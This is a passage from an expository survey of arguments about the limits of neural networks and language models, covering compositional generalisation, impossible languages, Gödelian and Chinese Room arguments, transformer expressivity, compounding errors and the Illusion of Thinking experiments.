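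### The SCAN experiments

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced a direct test, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network must translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. As *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises the results, the networks were almost perfect when the researchers divided the commands at random between training and testing. They did very poorly when the test commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, or contained a word that had appeared in training only by itself.

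In the best-known version, the network is trained on "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations but on "jump" only by itself, and must then carry out commands such as "jump twice". A person who learns a new verb can do this immediately. Lake and Baroni concluded that this ability was "still beyond the grasp of state-of-the-art neural networks", and hoped that later networks would have it. Unlike Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, this was a finding about particular networks, and Lake and Baroni presented it that way.

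A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested networks on new combinations of words they had already seen, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised more than before, but still not systematically. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), by other researchers, argues that the original test, SCAN, does not necessarily test strong generalisation. It also cites an experiment by Liska and colleagues, who trained identical networks from different random starts on a similar task and found that a small number learned to combine functions through ordinary training.

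*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) traces the failure to the training data, where "jump" never appears with any other word. The networks learned this real regularity. People ignore it because they have encountered thousands of verbs that combine with other words, while the networks were trained on only a handful.

### Practice in recombining

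Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a network this kind of experience. They trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 miniature languages. For each language, the network received up to 14 worked examples and had to answer new queries. The meanings of the words changed from one language to the next, so memorising them did not help.

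In the language held out for testing, "dax", "wif" and "lug" stand for a red, a green and a blue circle. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The correct answer to "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue, green, red, green. Twenty-five people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for answers sampled from the network.

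The match is close partly because the researchers deliberately mixed human-like errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them. But when they took the network's most probable answers instead of sampling, the best of ten training runs got every query right.

For SCAN, they used a simpler method that swapped the meanings of words during training. The errors fell dramatically:

| SCAN test | Error after ordinary training | Error after practice in recombining |
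|---|---|---|
| Random division of commands | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| "Jump" seen only alone | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| New combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| New combinations with "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |

Both columns come from the same type of network, so the earlier failures on these tests were due to the training, not the network's design. The new method still failed every time on commands that required longer outputs than any in training. Lake and Baroni wrote that the method alone would not handle kinds of task that the network had never practised.

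In November 2026, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues examined the network more strictly in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They retrained it and reached 95.2% on the standard test queries. They then showed that little in the test is new, since 178 of its 200 grammars use combinations of rule types that also occur in training. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on inputs of two words to 64.5% on inputs of eight, although training had included inputs of every length up to eight.

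Their most telling experiment used two functions, one that reverses its arguments and one that keeps them in order. The examples showed how to use each function and combine the two. The researchers then asked the network to apply the functions three times in alternation, such as reverse, keep, reverse. It got none of these right. Yet when they posed the inner and outer parts as separate queries, it answered both correctly in 98.8% of cases. With the two functions swapped, it got 2.6% of the full queries right and both parts right every time.

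Willkomm and colleagues conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge remains open. They are right if the challenge is to guarantee systematicity by design, and no test score could meet that challenge. But a learner can have an ability without such a guarantee. The people in the 2023 experiment made mistakes too, and nobody has measured how people do on the harder queries. The network's failure is also quite specific, since a program that split each query and fed the first answer into the second question would almost always get the right result from it. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that the variety of the training text may hide a similar weakness in much larger models, which is plausible but goes beyond what they tested.

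### Impossible languages

In 1957 Chomsky thought statistical models could not tell a sentence from the same words in reverse order. By 2023 he had almost the opposite complaint. In a *New York Times* essay, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull objected that language models learn too much, because they learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones. The essay called such programs "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

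An impossible language, in this sense, breaks a rule that all human languages seem to follow. For example, grammatical rules refer to phrases inside other phrases, never to a word's numerical position in the sentence. No known language negates a sentence by adding a word after the third word, regardless of what the third word is.

Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on English and on systematically altered versions of it, ranging from random shuffles of the words to languages with rules that depend on counting word positions. The model learned English more easily than the altered languages, which contradicts the claim in its simple form.

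Three papers have challenged this result. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the model learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the hard ones were just more complex or more random. This objection is strong for the shuffled languages, since shuffling destroys patterns that any learner would use. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the languages arbitrary because it isn't based on a measure of how far each one departs from real languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extends the comparison to more languages and finds no stable boundary between possible and impossible ones, with the model often preferring the impossible variant.

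A newer experiment points the other way. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small reached a final loss of 0.83 on natural English, 1.63 on a version in which negation depended on whether the number of words was odd or even, and 1.81 on reversed English. Loss measures how badly a model predicts each next piece of text. The figure for reversed English needs caution, because reversal adds no complexity for a perfect predictor, which would give each sentence the same total probability in either direction. The gap must therefore come from the learner or the set-up. It could reflect a preference for human word order or simply earlier exposure to ordinary English.

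*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes a better design, using pairs of languages that differ only in the feature under study. It argues for using models because the ideal experiment, raising children with an impossible language, would be deeply unethical. On present evidence, the models probably have some preference for real languages, but it is weak, varies with which languages are compared, and does not match the human preference.

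The dispute is about whether a network that easily learned every impossible language would be a good model of a child. It doesn't bear on whether a machine can acquire English grammar, because such a network would still have learned English.

### Learning as children do

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that the success of language models undermines "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". The models do refute the claim that no learner could acquire grammar from text without built-in grammatical rules. But their success does not show that children can learn without such rules, because the models were trained on vastly more language than children hear.

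A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 100,000 times as many words. A learner with that much evidence may learn without a head start that a child needs. The method that worked on SCAN is similarly limited as evidence about children, since no child practises on thousands of invented languages, and Lake and Baroni do not claim that it describes how children learn.

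Researchers have begun to narrow the gap. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that started in 2023, entrants train models on at most 100 million words, and the best ones do well on tests of grammar. This makes it less likely that models learn grammar only because they are given so much text. Their training still differs from a child's experience, since they have usually been trained on the same text many times, while a child hears most sentences once, from people who are talking about things the child can see.

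## Arguments that mention no particular design: Gödel's theorem and the Chinese Room

Most of the arguments so far lost their force when someone built a kind of machine the arguer had not considered. The arguments of John Lucas, Roger Penrose and John Searle apply to anything that runs a program, so no new computer could refute them, though they may still fail for other reasons.

### What Gödel proved

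A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, precise enough for a computer to check whether a text is a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem: a consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statement about whole numbers. (Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. B. Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

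Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number. The relation between a proof and the formula it proves then becomes a relation between two numbers, which one can check by calculation, just as one can check whether one number divides another. He used this relation to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. That would amount to disproving G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which means that G is true.

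### Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned the theorem into an argument about minds:

1. A machine is by its nature "a concrete instantiation of a formal system".
2. So for any machine that is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

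The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if the argument works, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle. In a retrospective, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas explained why he had not used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. He chose Gödel's theorem because it gave him a sentence that is true as well as unprovable.

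Line 1 is the scope premise, and it still holds for digital computers. A neural network applies fixed arithmetic to its weights, so one could in principle list everything it would ever assert, just as one can list the theorems of a formal system. Lucas also protected the premise by definition. He wrote that if engineers built something too complicated to fit the description, it would no longer be a machine for the purposes of the discussion, and they would have created a mind. No technology can falsify a premise defended this way, but the conclusion then doesn't rule out engineers building minds.

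Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). One version concerns computations that never stop. Suppose A is a sound method for recognising them, meaning that A stops and outputs "this one never stops" only when that is true.

1. List all computations that take one number as input: C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on.
2. Use A to check whether Cₙ runs forever on input n. This check is itself a computation that takes one number, n, so it is somewhere on the list, say at position k.
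3. Now let n be k. The check on whether Cₖ runs forever on input k is the same computation as Cₖ on input k.
4. If the check stopped, it would be reporting that Cₖ never stops on input k, although that very computation had just stopped. Since A is sound, this cannot happen.
5. So Cₖ never stops on input k, and A never reports it. Anyone who knows that A is sound also knows this.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by following any algorithm they could know to be sound. He suggested that the brain exploits some physical process that no computer can simulate, and looked for it in a future theory of quantum gravity. His suggestion contradicts the premise Fox defends, that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine. Nobody has found the kind of process Penrose needs.

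### What the argument needs us to know

We can see only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. It cannot prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem), so to do better than the machine, a person has to know that the machine is consistent.

A person may have good grounds to think that a small system with familiar axioms is consistent. It is hard to see what grounds anyone could have for thinking this about a system that captured everything a mathematician could ever prove, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, learned in 1902 that the system he had spent years building was inconsistent, when the second volume of his book on it was already at the printer.

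Penrose's version has the same gap, at the words "anyone who knows that A is sound". In 1994 he tried to close it with another argument, which assumes mathematicians know that they themselves are sound. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not mathematicians are machines. In 1951 Gödel had drawn the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve. He believed the first but did not think his theorem proved it.

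Lucas answered that people are consistent in the sense that matters, because they give up a contradiction when they notice one. But a program can do this too. Turing had distinguished errors of functioning, in which a part breaks and the machine does something its design does not allow, from errors of conclusion, in which every part works but the machine still produces a false statement. A machine that draws general conclusions from limited evidence will sometimes make errors of conclusion. It follows exact rules, but its statements need not be consistent, so Gödel's theorem does not limit which statements it can produce. People seem to be fallible in much the same way.

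### Turing's reply to the mathematical objection

Turing responded to this type of argument eleven years before Lucas published his version. His short answer was that people had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the limit he had proved for machines does not apply to the human intellect.

Turing went further, because he thought the feeling of superiority was genuine. Someone who asks a machine the question it must fail on knows that any definite answer will be wrong. But people often give wrong answers themselves, Turing wrote, and they can score this "petty triumph" over only one machine at a time. Another machine may answer the question correctly. For example, adding G to a system as a new axiom produces a system that proves G in one line and has a different Gödel sentence of its own.

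Lucas replied that he did not need to beat all machines at once, only whichever one his opponent claimed was equal to his mind. That would be enough if he could always tell whether the machine was consistent, so his reply faces the earlier objection again.

C. H. Whiteley, in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's best-known example is a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but it would be odd to conclude that they have a higher kind of mind than Lucas.

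None of these objections depends on progress in computing. Turing's objection would be just as good if nobody had ever built a computer larger than the one at Manchester. The theorems still limit every computer, but nobody has shown that the limit doesn't apply to humans too. People have since also used the theorems in arguments about AI safety.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Penrose also held the more practical view that computers calculate without the understanding that mathematics requires. He illustrated it with a chess position in which White, badly short of pieces, could draw by keeping its wall of pawns unbroken. The program Deep Thought captured a rook with one of the pawns, which opened the wall and lost the game.

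This view does not follow from Gödel's theorem. Mathematicians almost never need the Gödel sentence of the system they work in, and a machine confined to one system could still prove nearly everything they care about. Whether it would find the proofs is an empirical question.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was a demanding test. It implies a strict limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula overestimates that count by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that size cannot exceed about 1.1 million, and similar limits hold for all larger numbers. Computers had checked the hypothesis in trillions of cases, but it covers infinitely many, so checking cases one by one cannot prove it.

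Mathematicians expected a proof to need new ideas. Terence Tao said in March 2026 that they prized such problems partly because a solution would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). He later speculated that a proof with AI assistance might come in 2050.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a related problem in which functions take the place of whole numbers. That argument relies on counting certain points several times over, and it was hard to find an equivalent for whole numbers. In Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*,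 he combined two ideas from a simpler problem and guided the search to the right setting, but then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For a sum with X terms, Claude proposed chaining together √X copies of a known construction, the theta lift, each of which imitates one of the repeated counts. Alpöge expected that line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers, had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check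 of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

The proof refutes the expectation that computers could not supply ideas for mathematics at this level. Alpöge's guidance does not change that, because he says Claude contributed ideas that left him in awe. The proof also leaves less reason to accept Penrose's theory, because if ordinary computation can produce work that seemed to require deep insight, there is less need for exotic physics to explain how people do it.

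But the proof does not affect the Gödelian argument. Lean is a formal system, the result is a theorem of that system, and Gödel never ruled out formal systems proving such theorems. A machine could settle every famous conjecture and still have a Gödel sentence. The certification also illustrates the consistency problem. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they never accept a false proof, but it holds only relative to set theory, so anyone who relies on it, human or machine, has to trust that set theory is consistent.

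Another complaint is that nobody can read the result. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof's length at 60,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight they can share, which this one does not yet do. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, written with AI assistance, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. A shortened version of the proof, at 76,000 lines, appeared within five days. The difficulty of reading the proof is a good reason to want a better one, but it is not evidence that the machine lacked insight, since an unreadable argument can still contain the right ideas.

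### The Chinese Room

Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a different kind of argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), responding to programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, and the program has to infer whether he ate it. Some researchers said that such programs literally understood the stories.

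Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in Chinese questions, and he matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes out other characters. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program does only what he does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

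According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply object that a process the man carries out step by step might have properties that he lacks and is not aware of.

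The Chinese Room also makes the system sound much simpler than it would be. If a language model uses 100 billion weights to produce each short piece of text, a man doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need over 30,000 years to produce a single piece. Intuitions about whether such a process involves understanding are weak evidence, so the thought experiment supports its conclusion less than it seems to, though this doesn't prove that the system understands.

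The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man could be moving the robot's arms without knowing it. A supporter of the reply can accept this and say that the connections give the symbols meaning whether or not the man knows about them.

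Searle thought that some machines can understand. He regarded the brain as a biological machine, and thought that an artificial one with the same causal powers could have a mind. He argued that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) draws on the Chinese Room, among much else, to argue that neural networks will never produce general intelligence at any scale. But if the Chinese Room works against neural networks, it works just as well against any other program that might replace them.

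Searle grants at the start that the computer performs perfectly, so better performance cannot refute him. For the same reason, his argument does not predict that a computer will fail at any task. Someone who cites the Chinese Room as a reason to expect poor translations or bad medical advice has misread it.

Turing had hoped that a machine's performance would end this sort of dispute. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan just as well, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that most people would drop Jefferson's objection after enough answers like this, since they would otherwise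 have no grounds for believing that other people think. Searle still held to the objection, replying that the question was what we attribute to other people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do.

### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller combined an argument like Searle's with testable predictions. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it, which normally concerns something outside language. They argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, because it is given the expressions but not what speakers intend to communicate by them.

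They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk easily. Then A writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is and cannot help.

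Bender and Koller gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and it continued the text without giving any useful advice. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", which it could not do reliably, and they expected the problem to be beyond any pure language model. This was an in-principle claim about performance, and it was soon shown to be wrong. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in the same year as their paper, also learned only by predicting text. Given a few worked examples, it added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with about 80%. The writer Gwern Branwen tried both of their tests on GPT-3 and reported sensible advice about the bear and correct sums, at least with suitably worded prompts. Language models now do both tasks easily.

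The octopus was a misleading comparison because it had read only two people's messages, whereas GPT-3's training text ran to hundreds of billions of words and included a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons. The scope premise was that text holds too little information about the world for a learner to give useful answers about new situations. This was plausible for a single telegraph cable and for GPT-2, but not for text in general.

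If meaning is defined as a relation to something that a text-only learner never encounters, then correct sums don't explain how such a learner could grasp it, and a further argument is needed. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have mostly questioned the definition instead. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model can pick up from text. For example, people know what "dragon" means although there are no dragons to point to.

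Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen drew on a view held by many philosophers of language, that a name refers to a particular person because of a chain of use that leads back to that person, not because of what the speaker knows. Saul Kripke gave the example of someone whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is that he discovered certain axioms. The axioms in fact came from Dedekind, but the speaker still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argued that the words a language model learns from have such histories too, so the model's own words might refer to things in the world even if it has never perceived them. This is a strong reply to the claim that a model's words have no connection to the world, but it does not establish that the model understands them, and they did not say that it does.

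William Merrill and colleagues made part of the question mathematical in 2021. They considered a learner that can find out from text whether two expressions have the same value, for example from a programmer's test stating that two pieces of code give the same result. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can learn to reproduce all the relations of meaning. If values can depend on context, as they do in English, no algorithm can do this for every such language. Like Gold's theorem, the negative result concerns a guarantee over a whole class of languages, so it leaves open how much a model can learn about English.

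Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained on text alone, but many current models also learn from images, sound or the results of actions. Someone who accepts their definition of meaning could therefore agree that these models learn some meaning. Searle could not agree, because he held that a camera only gives the machine more symbols.

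## Arguments about the limits of large language models, 2020 to 2026

Bender and Koller's argument was about what a language model learns from. Other recent arguments are about how the model computes, how it produces text, or how hard it is to find the right weights. Several rest on theorems or exact formulas, so their assumptions about the machine are fairly easy to see.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

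A transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, turns each token of text into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads score the positions in the text and average information from them, giving more weight to positions with higher scores. The network processes all positions of its input at once, which makes it quick to train on many processors. But a model with 50 layers performs only 50 rounds of computation to produce each token, however long its input is.

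Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that, for any such transformer, a small share of the bits in a long input can be fixed so that they attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other bits, however long the input is. The transformer must therefore make mistakes on parity, the subject of the 1969 theorem about perceptrons, because flipping an ignored bit changes the right answer but not the output.

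Real transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. For these Hahn proved less. With n tokens, changing one of them changes the final numbers by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, so on long inputs the model's confidence falls towards that of a coin toss. But a model that is only 50.01% confident can still be right every time. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that computes parity for inputs of any length:

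1. The first layer averages the bits. This gives k/n, where k is the number of ones.
2. A small network inside that layer uses the average to mark position number k.
3. The second layer has two heads, one that gives more weight to odd positions and one that gives more weight to even positions. Comparing them shows whether the marked position is odd or even, and so whether k is.

Chiang and Cholak's transformer for parity, with weights set by hand, made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and they showed that a standard rescaling step can keep its confidence high. But when they trained transformers on parity in the usual way, training never found weights that worked. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer version that need not be adapted to the input's length.

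*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. This is much like the perceptron theorem, and in both cases a second layer removes the limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a more general result in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They showed that a transformer that stores its numbers with a realistic number of digits can compute in one pass only what a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute. Such a circuit consists of layers of units that each check whether enough of their inputs are on. A longer input can add units to the layers, but the number of layers stays the same. These circuits can compute parity, but if certain widely believed conjectures hold, they cannot solve linear equations exactly or decide whether a logical formula can be made true, at least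 for large inputs.

The conclusion that language models cannot do these things depends on the premise that a language model answers in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal did not assume this. They pointed out that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, which a language model does whenever it writes more than one token. Hahn likewise cautioned that his results were not necessarily conclusive evidence of practical limits.

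Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew a broader conclusion in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He called the reasoning of language models "very, very primitive" because they use the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. He said people spend more time on harder problems. He was right that the computation per token is fixed, and he noted that the total grows with the length of the answer. But a model can also write tokens that are not part of the answer, and write more of them when the problem is hard.

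### What written steps add

Given the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, a model can keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even by writing "odd, odd, even, odd". Each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit, so the model can compute it in one pass. For n bits the model makes n passes, each building on the one before, so the number of rounds of computation now grows with the length of the input.

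Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from such steps. Their results assume a slightly generalised design and the usual conjectures about which problems are hard:

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what circuits of fixed depth can |
| About log n | Slightly more at best. It still cannot always tell whether one-way links lead from one point of a network to another |
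| About n | Also any yes-or-no task that needs only a fixed amount of memory while reading from left to right |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that ordinary computers can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result, that with T written steps a transformer can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can. The class of problems in the last row of the table is about as much as anyone could ask a practical machine to solve, since ordinary computers also fail on problems outside that class once the inputs are large enough.

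The steps take time and are sometimes unavoidable. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that with hard attention, the chain for parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. But writing steps makes learning easier. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning parity with intermediate steps than without, which may help explain why Chiang and Cholak's training failed.

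*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a trained model loses its chain of thought. One task was to combine a list of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement, with each item on the list drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements. Small transformers that wrote down the running result were right at every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the chain just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. They also tested open reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights on two sets of competition mathematics problems, where erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did.

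Nobody knows how well a model could in principle do on the mathematics problems in one pass, so this part of the experiment shows only that these models depend on their chains of thought. On the whole, the one-pass theorems still hold, and developers have avoided the limits they describe by letting models write before they answer.

### Errors that add up

Writing more tokens also gives a model more chances to go wrong. LeCun (2024), on a slide for a talk at Harvard, called language models "doomed" for this reason. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

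P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or one chance in 23,000. According to the slide, the problem could not be fixed "without a major redesign".

The formula is correct for a machine whose errors occur at a constant rate, are independent, and can never be repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists these three assumptions and notes that the exponential decay depends on them. LeCun had called independence "a very strong assumption" in his interview. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, a 2025 version of the slide stated this assumption explicitly but kept the same conclusion.

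Independence matters because errors may cluster. Suppose that 1% of tokens are wrong on average, but all the errors occur in one answer out of ten, perhaps because the model misunderstood the question. Then the other nine answers contain no errors, whatever their length. But clustering does not always help. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which each error left in the text makes later errors more likely. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% with each step, it reaches about 2% after 300 steps. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to real systems.

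In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They argue that most tokens follow almost automatically from the preceding text and only a few involve decisions. If a 1,000-token answer contains 20 decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, and the other tokens are safe, the answer is correct 82% of the time. They cite a study in which about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. But if the share of risky tokens stays at 9% as the text grows, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of decisions grows more slowly than the text, as Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize.

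The assumption that errors cannot be corrected makes the largest difference. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token and, once off track, recovers with probability 0.1 at each token. In the long run it is on track 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) of the time, or about 91%, and this figure does not fall as the text gets longer. Recovery is useful when only the final result counts, as when a model checks a calculation before answering.

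A reliable checker is better still. If a program rejects every wrong step and the model tries again, 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate take about 1,010 attempts on average, and every accepted step is correct. This is roughly how AI systems write proofs in Lean. If each of the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a one-in-a-million chance of an irreparable error, the chance of a correct proof would be about one in 24 million.

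LeCun expected future systems to refine a plan internally before putting it into words. He knew that language models could instead generate many answers and select the best, but called this "incredibly wasteful". This method does use a great deal of computation, but it works, and today's leading language models still write one token after another. In a January 2026 interview summarised by NYU (2026), LeCun continued to warn that the industry's focus on language models was leading to a dead end. He has other reasons, including doubts about how well such models understand the physical world, but the argument from compounding errors is refuted as a general claim about language models. It still applies when a system takes many unchecked steps that it cannot undo, such as sending messages or deleting files.

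### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published experiments that seemed to show a collapse of this kind. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write a long chain of thought, including versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. It used four puzzles with adjustable difficulty, whose solutions a program could check move by move. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

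On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were still under their 64,000-token limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

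Critics soon objected that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could write, and that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the researchers had counted failures on such cases against the models. Alex Lawsen made both points in a comment titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen later said that it was written partly as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles was right.

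The objection about length explains only part of the result. The table assumes about ten tokens per move, and its last column gives the chance of a perfect solution if a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

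Fifteen discs are clearly too many for the token limit, but the models were already failing at around ten, when the list of moves would still have fitted. A small, constant error rate might also explain the apparently sudden collapse (last column), because a single wrong move counted as failure. That cannot fully explain the results either, since one model handled the 31 moves for five discs almost perfectly but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers thought it had probably seen fewer examples of that puzzle in training.

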